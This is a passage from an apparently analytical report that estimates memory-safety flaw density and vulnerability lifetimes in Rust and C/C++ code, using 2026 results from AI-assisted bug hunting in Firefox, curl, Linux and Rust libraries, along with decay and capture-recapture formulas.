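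Vander Stoep suggests several likely reasons. The unsafe marking leaves most of Rust's checks on, developers usually enclose unsafe code in small units that can be reviewed separately, and reviewers look at it more closely. Android's software for ultra-wideband radio had only two uses of unsafe code in 2022. Extra scrutiny of them led Google to a possible race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations.

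### What AI audits found in Rust

The age correction assumes that people had missed flaws in Rust code. Several groups tested this in 2026 by searching widely used Rust code with AI, and found flaws that earlier testing had missed.

Almost every Rust program depends on the standard library, which contains a lot of unsafe code beneath interfaces that programmers can treat as safe. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several memory-safety flaws in the library using an AI scanning system. A program with no unsafe code of its own could trigger some of them.

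Earlier efforts were more reassuring. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a contest in which participants wrote mathematical proofs that parts of the library are safe. They found errors in specifications and documentation, but no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. Both results can be right, because a proof covers only the functions someone chose to verify (one of the larger proofs directly covered 19), while a scanner can search all the code.

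Conventional tools found memory errors in Rust before AI did. Bae and colleagues had earlier built one such tool, Rudra, and run it on 43,000 Rust packages. Georgia Tech reports that they found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs (about one per 163 packages), including two in the standard library. Two of the three kinds of error in Bae's 2026 results resemble kinds the team designed Rudra to detect. So even well-known kinds of error had survived in some of the most important Rust code.

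In *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code* (Davidoff, 2026), the leader of the Rust Secure Code Working Group reports using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to find dozens of issues in popular Rust libraries. They varied in severity, and none were devastating. Davidoff concentrated on memory errors because a Rust tool called Miri can confirm most of them with near certainty, which removes false alarms. The worst issue was an out-of-bounds write in a library for decoding JPEG XL images, and it affected only 32-bit systems. Davidoff had already fuzzed that library without finding the flaw. He found no issues in a different JPEG XL decoder, which Firefox and Chromium are adopting.

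The Rust Foundation hired Jacob Finkelman to do similar work, starting in June 2026. In the foundation's *My First Month as AI Security Engineer in Residence*, he describes scanning more than 200 high-priority crates and says many of the reports were valid bugs, but doesn't give a total.

The largest published count comes from *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026), in which the security researcher Sergey Gordeychik posted results from an AI-assisted search. By 6 August he had confirmed 63 findings by reproducing each one in running code. He had sent 71 reports to maintainers, who had fixed or otherwise resolved 33. Six of the findings were in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, three in text-display software connected with Google Fonts, and two in Chromium's Rust code for processing images.

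Not all 63 findings are memory-safety flaws. They include logic bugs, inputs that make a program extremely slow, and panics, in which a Rust program deliberately stops when something goes wrong. A panic is often the result of Rust's protections, which end the program on an invalid access that might corrupt memory in C. An attacker may still be able to take a service offline by triggering a panic. Some of the findings involve unsafe code, but Gordeychik's announcement doesn't give a count for each class.

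Anthropic's model found several dozen cases in which the Rust compiler itself accepts code that it should reject, according to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026). One of them lets a program without unsafe code read freed memory. That bug dates from April 2019, and the Rust developers had not fixed it as of 3 December 2026, when about 178 similar issues were open. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes another compiler bug of this kind, which was 11 years old when it came to light in October.

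These bugs add almost nothing to the flaw density of ordinary products. Anthropic describes its findings as bugs, not as security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. The Rust Project says that known bugs of this type have "rarely if ever affected production systems", and that exploiting the 11-year-old one requires deliberately malicious code. These bugs matter more to anyone who relies on the compiler to contain code from an untrusted author. Their age also suggests that flaws can survive for years even in one of the most closely studied Rust programs.

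### Unsound code and reachable flaws

Most of the memory errors in these audits are cases of unsound code. A Rust library is unsound if a program with no unsafe code of its own could use it in a way that breaks the memory rules. Rust developers treat this as a defect even if no existing program uses the library that way.

A Rust library is unsound if safe code can make it corrupt memory, even by misusing it. C has no equivalent standard. If a C library corrupts memory because a program passes it the wrong length, the manual usually makes the caller responsible, and nobody files a report against the library. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against comparing CVE counts between the languages because people handle potential memory-safety vulnerabilities differently in each. By Rust's standard, a large share of C libraries would be unsound.

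A flaw in a library adds to exposure only if attackers can reach it, which requires a product to include the library, use the faulty part, and let an attacker influence that part's input. CVE-2025-48530 would probably have met these conditions if it had shipped, since phones decode images from strangers. Most of the findings in crates have no published analysis of which products they affect.

Rust programs often use libraries that depend on other libraries, so a flaw can be reachable in a product whose makers have never heard of the faulty code. Gordeychik found several flaws two or three layers below a larger application. Before a fix reaches users, each intermediate library has to publish a new version, and the product's makers have to adopt it.

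The audits therefore raise the estimate of unsound Rust code considerably but the estimate of reachable flaws only a little. They also support the age correction, because Davidoff found errors in code that he had already fuzzed. For Rust that receives as much review as Android's, a forecaster could reasonably start from about 1 memory-safety flaw per million lines of code, including latent flaws, with a range of 0.2 to 5.

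That range could change quickly. If an AI audit of Android's Rust found ten more reachable flaws (a hypothetical number), the density of known flaws would rise to 2.2 per MLOC, with a range of 1.1 to 3.9 to allow for chance. The gap with C and C++ would still be over 100-fold by the whole-platform estimate. Auditors would have to find about 150 flaws to narrow it to tenfold.

### The same tools on C and C++

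AI has also been finding more flaws in C and C++, so a rise in the Rust count alone would not show that the gap is closing. FORGE Lab used the same family of scanning tools on the Linux kernel, which is mostly C. In *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, Zhang (2026) reports 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes from those reports, and eight demonstrations that an ordinary user could gain full control of a machine. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release, all found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to LWN's *Firefox* item on the announcement.

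Neither number is directly comparable with Bae's "several" flaws in the Rust standard library, because the kernel and the browser are far larger, the teams may have spent different amounts of effort, and the totals are not limited to memory errors. The totals do show that heavily tested C and C++ products still had many flaws that AI could find. The 70% figures for Microsoft and Chromium are less useful here because they measure the share of flaws that were memory errors, not the number of flaws per line of code.

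A Rust program can have few memory errors and still have many vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, disclosed 44 CVEs in uutils, a Rust rewrite of the basic Unix file and text commands. Arthur points out in *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary* that Rust's compiler checks had caught none of them. According to the Rust consultancy corrode, the largest group involved race conditions in handling file paths, which is why Ubuntu 26.04 kept the older C versions of the commands for copying, moving and deleting files.

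### Code unlike Android's

Android's developers are experienced, and its reviewers pay close attention to unsafe code. A forecaster who knows nothing about a team's review could instead assume that its unsafe code is as flawed as C. If 4% of the code is unsafe, the 300 and 1,000 figures give 12 to 40 memory-safety flaws per MLOC. That is 25 times lower than the rate for C and C++, and probably still too pessimistic for most professional teams. Davidoff's 2020 scan of crates.io, the public collection of Rust libraries, suggests that 4% is a fair average, since about 95% of the code there was safe.

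Libraries vary widely around this average. *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2026) examined the 10,000 most used crates for potentially dangerous operations, including unsafe code and access to files and networks. It found none in 3,434 crates, while 3% of the crates contained 85% of all such operations. A product's memory-safety risk therefore depends heavily on whether it includes any of that 3%. Rust translated automatically from C can contain much more unsafe code and needs a separate estimate.

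Other memory-safe languages need separate estimates. Google describes memory errors in Android's Java code as exceptionally rare, but every Java process on Android also relies on underlying C or C++ code. Go can lose its memory safety when two parts of a program change the same data at once, so Davidoff ranks it below Rust. Android's figure of 0.2 per million lines of code covers only the Rust code, so a forecaster should add the flaws in any C or C++ libraries that the program calls.

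## Checking the ageing estimate against what AI has found in old code

In 2026, AI systems searched C and C++ code that people had reviewed for decades, which was the first large test of the decay formula. The formula allows for a few flaws that survive for 15 to 27 years, like the ones that got most of the publicity. The number of flaws found is harder to reconcile with the formula, and suggests that old code held more of them than earlier measurements of flaw lifetimes implied.

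### What the formula predicts for a new search

If developers add flaws at a steady pace, the formula also predicts that the average age of the flaws still in the code equals the mean lifetime of the flaws already found. A new method that finds old and young flaws equally well should therefore find Firefox flaws that are 3.7 years old on average, the mean lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured. A much higher average would mean that earlier methods had been missing some flaws, which built up as the code aged.

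Since people remove a fraction 1/λ of the latent flaws each year, their number is:

latent flaws = flaws found per year × λ

If a new search finds more flaws than this, the formula has underestimated the stock.

### Firefox's stock of flaws

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* is the fullest public account of such a search. The model found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. It rated 80 moderate, because the victim would have to take unusual steps, and 11 low.

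Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outsiders reported 41 of the April flaws, and Mozilla's own staff found 111 in addition to the 271 found with AI. About a third of the 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other AI models and a third from older techniques such as fuzzing. AI therefore found at least 345 of the 423, and some of the outsiders probably used it too.

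In 2025, Mozilla fixed flaws at a rate of 240 to 360 a year. With a mean lifetime of 3.7 years, the formula gives a stock of about 900 to 1,300 latent flaws at the start of 2026. Mozilla then fixed about 550 between February and April, roughly half of the estimated stock.

That is barely possible. Mozilla had pointed the system only at particular files and functions. Even if the models found every flaw there, the formula is right only if those areas held more than a quarter of all Firefox's flaws. Mozilla chose the areas partly by judging where the risk was highest, so a quarter isn't absurd. But two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

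A shorter lifetime makes the problem worse, because it implies a smaller stock of flaws. Shi and colleagues' median lifetime of 308 days for Firefox flaws implies a mean of 1.2 years and a stock of about 290 to 440, but Mozilla fixed 423 in April alone.

### Flaws that survived for decades

Mozilla published 12 of its bug reports and gave an age for two of the flaws. A 15-year-old flaw was in the code for a web page element, and a 20-year-old flaw was in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. A third report concerns code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had already fuzzed extensively.

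Anthropic had described similar finds in April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found flaws in every major operating system and browser, many of them ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old memory error in OpenBSD's network code that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old out-of-bounds write in FFmpeg, a video library fuzzed so often that researchers have written papers about how to fuzz it.

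The mistake behind the FFmpeg flaw dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Counting from 2003 would make the flaw 23 years old.

The table compares these ages with the decay formula. The OpenBSD row uses the mean of about five years implied by Ozment and Schechter's counts, and the FFmpeg row uses the average for all 11 projects in the 2022 study.

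| Flaw | Age when found (years) | Mean lifetime (years) | Share of flaws that the formula expects to last that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, page element | 15 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| FFmpeg, video decoder | 16 | 4.1 | 2.0% |
| Firefox, XSLT | 20 | 3.7 | 0.4% |
| OpenBSD, network code | 27 | 5 | 0.5% |

These shares are small, but the searches found many flaws. Among 271 Firefox flaws, the formula predicts about 18 that are over ten years old, five over 15 and one over 20. For OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter's model estimates that about 40 flaws remained undiscovered in the oldest code when their study ended. With a five-year mean lifetime, about one of those would remain 20 years later. The one very old flaw found in each project therefore matches the formula's prediction. Finding "many" flaws over ten years old would also fit, because the formula predicts several hundred among the thousands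 that Anthropic found.

The flaws in Mozilla's sample look a little older than the ageing estimate predicts. If Mozilla had drawn its 12 reports at random, the chance under that estimate that two or more of the flaws would be at least 15 years old is about 2%. But Mozilla describes its selection as somewhat arbitrary, and it may have included a 20-year-old flaw because it makes a good example.

### The ages of a whole sample

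A proper test of the ageing estimate needs the age of every flaw in a sample, and nobody appears to have published that for AI-found flaws in Firefox or the Linux kernel. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of its open-source findings listed 95 public CVEs by 2 November, about 70% of them memory errors. It gives the project, class and severity of each, but not the date when the flaw entered the code.

The best figures come from curl, a data-transfer program and library written in C. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in a 2026 post that curl vulnerabilities are eight years old on average when reported. That is about twice the average in the 2022 study, though close to its figures for OpenSSL and tcpdump. A daily.dev summary of an earlier Stenberg post gives a median of over seven years. The oldest flaw at that time was a logic bug introduced nearly 25 years earlier.

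Stenberg's average covers curl's whole history, so most of the flaws in it probably predate AI scanning. That makes it a baseline for the flaws AI finds, some of which have been much older. The flaw that prompted the post had been in the code for 24.97 years. In June the security company AISLE set a new record with a flaw that had first shipped on 22 March 2001. With an eight-year mean, about 4% of flaws should last at least 25 years, so a few such cases don't contradict the formula. The average age of the flaws reported in 2026 alone would be more informative. If it is well above eight years, older methods were leaving a stock of old flaws undiscovered.

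### Project Glasswing's totals

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to makers of critical software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs network services for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

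The latest total is much larger. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the data come from a survey of only some partners and that it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

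The May and October figures don't form a trend, because the first counts only serious flaws and the Cloud Security Alliance notes that the programme later took in about 150 more organisations. The totals are also weak evidence about decay, because Anthropic has not published ages or lines of code with them, and much of the partners' software may be neither old nor written in C. They do show how many flaws can remain in code that well-funded security teams look after. In four months, the partners who answered the survey verified more flaws than the 93,450 CVEs published in total between January and early November.

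### Do repeat scans find fewer flaws?

If the stock of flaws is finite, repeated scans of the same code should eventually find less. Mozilla expects this, and titled its April announcement "The zero-days are numbered". According to the announcement, as quoted by LWN, cheap discovery erodes attackers' long-standing advantage of being able to spend months looking for a single flaw.

So far in Firefox, a later AI scan has found more vulnerabilities than an earlier one. According to a reader's comment on LWN, Mozilla fixed 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148 that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. Two releases later, Mythos Preview found 271. Another reader objected that nobody had run the two models under the same conditions, and Mozilla partly credits better techniques for directing the models for the increase. Still, the first scan did not leave the second with less to find.

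Newer models can find flaws that older ones could not, so the number of findable flaws grows even as developers fix the known ones. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, which gives some idea of how fast models are improving.

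curl has the best public record of one codebase under repeated search. The table draws on AISLE's account, on Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, on Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, on Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and on VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

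| When | Who searched | What they found in curl |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | AISLE | 29 valid findings, of which 5 became CVEs |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | 5 reports, of which 1 was a vulnerability |
| June 2026 release | AISLE and others | 18 CVEs, 6 of them from AISLE |
| October 2026 release | All reporters | 22 vulnerabilities |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 34 reports: 6 low-severity vulnerabilities, 19 rejected, 9 awaiting assessment |

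Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl in May, but other searchers found 18 more within weeks. A low count from one tool is therefore weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities remain, at least until other tools also find few.

Curl's flaws may be getting less severe even though their number isn't falling. Stenberg describes one of the October flaws as significant and the other 21 as less serious, and all six that curl has confirmed from OSS Scanner are low severity. AISLE told SecurityWeek that curl's easy bugs are long gone. The same pattern would appear if people had begun to report more of the minor flaws they used to ignore, so the evidence for a decline in severity is weak.

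OSS Scanner could provide better evidence, because Anthropic will use it to scan the same projects periodically. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl joined in late October and received its first report on 5 November. He believes Anthropic doesn't officially disclose which model it uses or how often it rescans. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a change in findings comes from fewer remaining vulnerabilities or a different model.

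Reports to the Linux kernel's security list are a different sign that the stock of bugs is limited. In the LWN discussion of Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), a developer who handles these reports wrote that the list had received two or three a week about two years earlier, but five to ten a day by March 2026, most of them correct. The list was also receiving duplicate reports from different people every day, which had never happened before. The developer suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and hoped that this was clearing a long backlog.

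Duplicates matter because the overlap between two searches gives an estimate of the total. If one search finds a flaws, a second independent search finds b, and c flaws are in both, the code contains roughly:

N = a × b / c

Suppose the first search finds 100 flaws, the second finds 80, and 20 are in both. The second search found 20 of the first one's 100 flaws, so its 80 are probably about a fifth of all the flaws, which makes the total about 400. If 60 were in both, the total would be about 133. The estimate is usually too low, because flaws that are easy for one tool to find tend to be easy for another, and it leaves out any flaw that neither tool could find.

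Published overlaps are too inconsistent to use in this formula with much confidence. In the Echo test of three models, 100 of the 121 potential issues came from only one model. VulnCheck counted 1,670 duplicates among the 7,349 findings on Anthropic's public ledger in November, or 23%, up from two duplicates in September. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. But Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, so the jump probably also reflects bookkeeping.

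No project in this evidence reports a clear fall in yield. Later searches of Firefox and curl found more flaws, but stronger models and more searchers account for an unknown part of the increase.

### Objections to reading these results as a test

Anthropic and Mozilla did not choose their targets at random. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors in critical C and C++ software, partly because people had audited it so often that only difficult bugs would be left. Companies then publicise the oldest finds. The published ages therefore can't be used as an average, and a few headlines don't justify replacing 3.7 years with 20.

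Selection matters less for the counts, because if a team finds 345 flaws in part of a browser, the whole browser had at least that many, however the team picked the files. And if heavy auditing had removed nearly all the flaws from old code, AI should have found the fewest flaws in the most audited projects.

Another doubt is whether these flaws matter. Mozilla rates bugs as high severity based on the type of crash they cause, and generally doesn't try to build an exploit. An attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over a computer through Firefox. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. By November, VulnCheck knew of attackers using only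 two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, neither of which was a memory-safety flaw.

These are good reasons not to assume that all 129,000 flaws are exploitable. But they don't answer the challenge to the decay estimate, because the older lifetime studies also counted CVEs whether or not they were exploitable. Mozilla's 2025 baseline likewise counts security fixes, not proven exploits. The number of exploited flaws is also small partly because defenders had a head start, and exploitation is getting easier. In Anthropic's tests on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

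The old lifetimes were misleading even if, as a third argument holds, AI has found nothing that people could not have found. Mozilla wrote in April that it had not seen a bug beyond the reach of an elite human researcher. But experts had too little time to find these flaws, even though they had the skill. In Anthropic's work on OpenBSD, a thousand runs of the model cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Few maintainers could have bought that much expert attention for that price. Patient attackers could also have found some of these flaws years ago, and nobody knows how many did.

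### A floor under the decay curve

The 2026 results fit a formula in which most flaws decay as before, while older methods almost never find the rest:

D(t) = D₀ × [h + (1 − h) × e^(−t/λ)]

Here h is the share of hidden flaws, and the other symbols are as before. When h is zero, this is the original formula. If h is 20% (an illustrative value) and the mean lifetime is 4.1 years, ten-year-old code has 3.7 times fewer flaws per line than new code, compared with 11 times fewer under the original formula. For 20-year-old code, the reduction is about fivefold instead of 130-fold.

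If developers wrote new and old code with the same care, new code still has more flaws per line for any value of h below 100%. This supports Android's decision to use memory-safe languages in new code first. However, the formula no longer supports the assumption that old code will become nearly free of flaws without better search methods.

Even a small share of hidden flaws matters, because they accumulate for as long as the project exists. Suppose that Firefox's developers added flaws at a constant pace for 25 years (an assumption for illustration), and that older methods were finding 300 a year. If 10% of the new flaws were hidden, Firefox would have contained about 830 hidden flaws at the start of 2026, in addition to the 1,100 flaws that the original formula predicts. Mozilla's fixes from February to April would then have removed a little over a quarter of all these flaws, rather than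 the half implied by the original formula. A quarter fits much better with Mozilla's remark about not having reached the bottom.

For a C or C++ project that people have searched heavily, a forecaster could reasonably start with a hidden share of 10% and test values up to 40%. The evidence doesn't establish a precise figure, but the ages of all the AI-found flaws in one large project would narrow the range. If nothing was hidden, a mean lifetime of 4.1 years implies that only about 9% of those flaws should be over ten years old.

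## Adjusting the estimate for faster discovery

When AI finds flaws faster, the mean lifetime measured in the past no longer describes the code. But a tenfold rise in finds doesn't justify dividing that lifetime by ten, because the rise has two possible causes. Searchers may be working through the same pool of flaws faster, or new tools may be finding flaws that earlier ones mostly missed. The first year's count can be the same in either case.

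### The rate depends on the searchers

The removal rate in the decay formula (1/λ, or 0.4 a year for a mean lifetime of 2.5 years) depends on the searchers as well as the code. If twice as many equally skilled people searched the same code, the rate would roughly double and the mean lifetime would halve.

AI models can find very different numbers of flaws in the same code. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, tested seven models on the same 12 parts of the Windows kernel. GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws in the last third of its budget, up from 22 in the middle third. In their last thirds, Grok 4.7 found one and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found two, so anyone who had run only those two models would have thought the code had few flaws left. Models also missed flaws in functions they had inspected. In 77 of 110 cases where a model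 found a previously unknown flaw, another model had already inspected the same function and never reported a flaw there.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three other models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. The models found the intended flaw in 6 of 54 attempts, and four of those were the same flaw. The attempts were short, so a larger budget would probably have raised the rate.

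To change the rate partway through a forecast, multiply each rate by the time it applied and add the results:

remaining flaws = N × e^(−(r₁ × t₁ + r₂ × t₂))

N is the number of flaws at the start, r₁ is the old rate, which applied for t₁ years, and r₂ is the rate during the t₂ years since AI search began. For example, if code starts with 1,000 flaws (an illustrative number), 135 remain after five years at a rate of 0.4, and two or three remain after one more year at a rate of 4.

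### Two record years with different sequels

Suppose a project has 400 latent flaws, and AI raises the discovery rate for each flaw tenfold, from 0.4 to 4 a year. Searchers find 400 × (1 − e^(−4)), or about 390, in the first year and about 7 in the second.

Suppose instead that AI can find 1,000 flaws that earlier tools almost never found, each at a rate of 0.5 a year. Searchers again find about 390 in the first year, but about 240 in the second.

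| Illustration (invented numbers) | Old stock of 400: found | Old stock of 400: left | New pool of 1,000: found | New pool of 1,000: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 393 | 7 | 393 | 607 |
| Year 2 | 7 | 0 | 239 | 368 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0 | 145 | 223 |

A project that finds a record number of flaws in its first year of faster discovery may have few left, or it may still have most of them. The Glasswing partners who reported finding bugs over ten times faster could be in either position.

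The second year's count separates the two cases only if the forecaster allows for new code and better models. If the stock stays at 400 with a discovery rate of 0.4, developers must be adding 160 flaws a year. If they keep adding flaws at that pace, searchers in the first project will find about 165 flaws in the second year instead of 7. The forecaster can exclude flaws in new code by counting only those in code that existed when the AI search began, much as Ozment and Schechter did with OpenBSD's oldest code.

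Better models have a similar effect. If a new model doubled the rate in the second project to 1 a year, searchers would find about 380 flaws in the second year, almost as many as in the first. The pool would seem not to have shrunk, although only about 220 of the original 1,000 flaws would remain. Running the old model alongside the new one, with its old budget, would show how much of the yield came from the improvement.

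Real code probably contains both kinds of flaw. In another illustration, a million lines of ten-year-old C++ started with 1,000 flaws, of which 10% were hidden from older methods and the rest had a mean lifetime of 4.1 years. Today, 100 hidden flaws and about 78 ordinary ones remain. If AI finds the ordinary flaws ten times as fast as before and the hidden ones at a rate of 0.5 per flaw per year, fewer than one ordinary flaw and about 37 hidden ones remain after two years. The result then depends mainly on the number of hidden flaws and how fast AI finds them, and hardly at all on the old mean lifetime.

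### Estimating the total from overlap

A second independent search can give an answer without a year's wait. The formula N = a × b / c, from the previous section, is the simplest form of a method called capture-recapture. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a new catch have tags.

*Beyond Automation* (2026) compared security testers who could use a language model with matched testers who could not. The 20 testers with AI found 104 distinct flaws, the 20 without it found 62, and 46 were in both sets. The formula gives a total of about 140 flaws. Together the groups found 120, so about 20 would remain undiscovered.

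That calculation assumes that the software did not change between searches, each search could have found any flaw, all flaws were equally easy to find, and neither search influenced the other. It also requires someone to recognise when two reports describe the same flaw. Fast-changing code breaks the first assumption. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes Dan Geer's suggestion that a company leave the flaws from a code review unfixed and see whether its testers also find them, but notes that the result may be of little use if developers add flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

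The searches also have to cover the same code. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports two searches of 15 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. A group of 45 cooperating agents found 266 flaws, agents working separately found 21, and 12 were in both sets. The formula gives a total of about 470 flaws. However, Anthropic had told the separate agents to focus on each project's core directories, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were elsewhere. Counting only the core, the estimate is about 230, with a range of 170 to 390 that accounts only for chance. The overlap gives no estimate for the rest of the code.

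Even 230 is probably too low, because both searches used the same model and so were likely to find the same easy flaws. Suppose 100 flaws are easy, with an 80% chance that any one search finds them, and 900 are hard, with a 5% chance. Two searches would each find about 125 flaws, with about 66 in common. The formula would then put the total at about 240, when the true number is 1,000. (These numbers are illustrative.)

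*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of this error. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times on 20 projects written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. On average, 57% of one run's findings also appeared in another run. If the runs were independent, this overlap would mean that each found about 57% of all the bugs. But a typical run found only 7.6% of the 2,457 bugs that the projects' developers fixed over the following 18 months.

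Two AI systems from different companies are a poor substitute for two independent searchers because they tend to find the same bugs. Other models found 87% of the developers' bugs that Luna had found in all nine runs, but only 5% of those it had never found. The study covers ordinary bugs in memory-safe languages, so the percentages may differ for memory-safety flaws in C.

A forecaster could compare an AI search with a very different one, such as a human audit. But if the two favor different kinds of flaw, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Developers and models did have different preferences in Paina and colleagues' study. It is therefore best to calculate the total both ways and treat the results as a rough range.

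### Estimating what repeated runs have missed

Fuzzing researchers use the results of a single long search to estimate what is left to find. *STADS* (2018) treats each distinct behaviour of a program as a species and applies the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists also use. The chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour is roughly f₁ / n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If 20 behaviours have appeared exactly once in 10 million inputs, the chance is two in a million, and another 10 million inputs should reveal no more than about 20 new behaviours.

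New behaviours are not necessarily flaws, and the estimate covers only those that fuzzer could reach as configured. A tool that explores the program differently can still find many others.

Repeated AI scans have the same limitation. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical AI scans of an old version of Pillow, an image library for Python. Each scan reported 125 to 147 suspect locations. Together they reported 243, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. The researchers then used the Chao2 estimator, which infers the number still unseen from how many findings appeared once and how many appeared twice. In its simple form, it is:

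unseen ≈ (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice)

They estimated that the scanner would eventually report about 302 locations, 80% of which it had reported after ten scans. But developers later fixed 21 disclosed vulnerabilities that were present in that version of Pillow, and the ten scans reported only four of them. The system's earlier, rule-based steps dropped 16 of the 21 before the AI model could judge them. The researchers say that 302 is not an estimate of Pillow's true number of vulnerabilities.

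Using several systems together finds more flaws but can still miss many. The same researchers ran five scanner configurations, with models from three companies, on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, which had 64 flaws that its developers later disclosed and fixed. The best configuration found 33, and all five together found 43. Four of the 21 they missed were in files that none of the scanners could parse, so rerunning the scanners would not have found those flaws.

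### How often two people find the same flaw

Studies of rediscovery measure how often people who look for flaws find the same ones. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined over 31,000 security reports for Chromium and Firefox, up to September 2022. Different people independently reported the same flaw in 8.63% of cases for stable Chromium releases and 9.27% for stable Firefox releases. Earlier studies with much smaller samples had similar results. Ozment found 7.69% in Microsoft's bulletins, based on 14 flaws, and Finifter and colleagues found about 4.6% in browser reward programmes.

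These percentages depend on how long a flaw stayed open. Chromium's developers took 81 days on average to fix a flaw in a stable release, and Firefox's took 74. If rediscovery is equally likely on any day, the percentages correspond to rates of about 0.41 and 0.48 a year. Those are close to the 0.4 implied by Google's figure for vulnerability lifetime, although the two measurements weren't designed to match.

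The assumption of a constant rate is only roughly right, because rediscoveries were most common in the first few days and then continued at a low level for a long time. Atefi and colleagues infer that people quickly find a limited pool of flaws, while others may stay hidden for long periods. Their data also exclude anyone who found a flaw and did not report it.

The flaws that attackers keep private may overlap less with those other people find. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite a RAND Corporation study in which zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average. Assuming a constant rate, that is about 0.14 a year, a third of the rate in the browser data. One likely reason is that attackers can keep a flaw for years only if it is hard for others to find.

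AI could make rediscovery much more common. If the rediscovery rate for Chromium flaws rose tenfold, somebody else would find 59% of them within the 81 days that a fix used to take. To bring that share back to 8.6%, developers would have to release fixes in about eight days.

Reports from 2026 suggest an increase. Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote on a security mailing list that perhaps a third of valid security bugs were being reported more than once. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* quotes the Linux founder as saying that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". The Linux project now tells people to treat such findings as already public.

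These accounts seem to conflict with Echo's test, in which three models had only one of 121 potential issues in common. The number of searchers can explain much of the difference. Suppose every flaw has a 5% chance of turning up in any one search. With two searches, only about 3% of the flaws found would turn up in both. With 50 searches, 78% of the flaws found would turn up in at least two. Popular software has many searchers, so little overlap between any two of them doesn't mean a flaw will stay secret.

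### Why overlap matters for exposure

To estimate exposure, a forecaster can often use the overlap directly, without estimating the total number of flaws. If a defender fixes everything one search found, an attacker who then runs the other search loses c of the b flaws it would have found. Calculating the share c / b doesn't require assuming that all flaws are equally easy to find.

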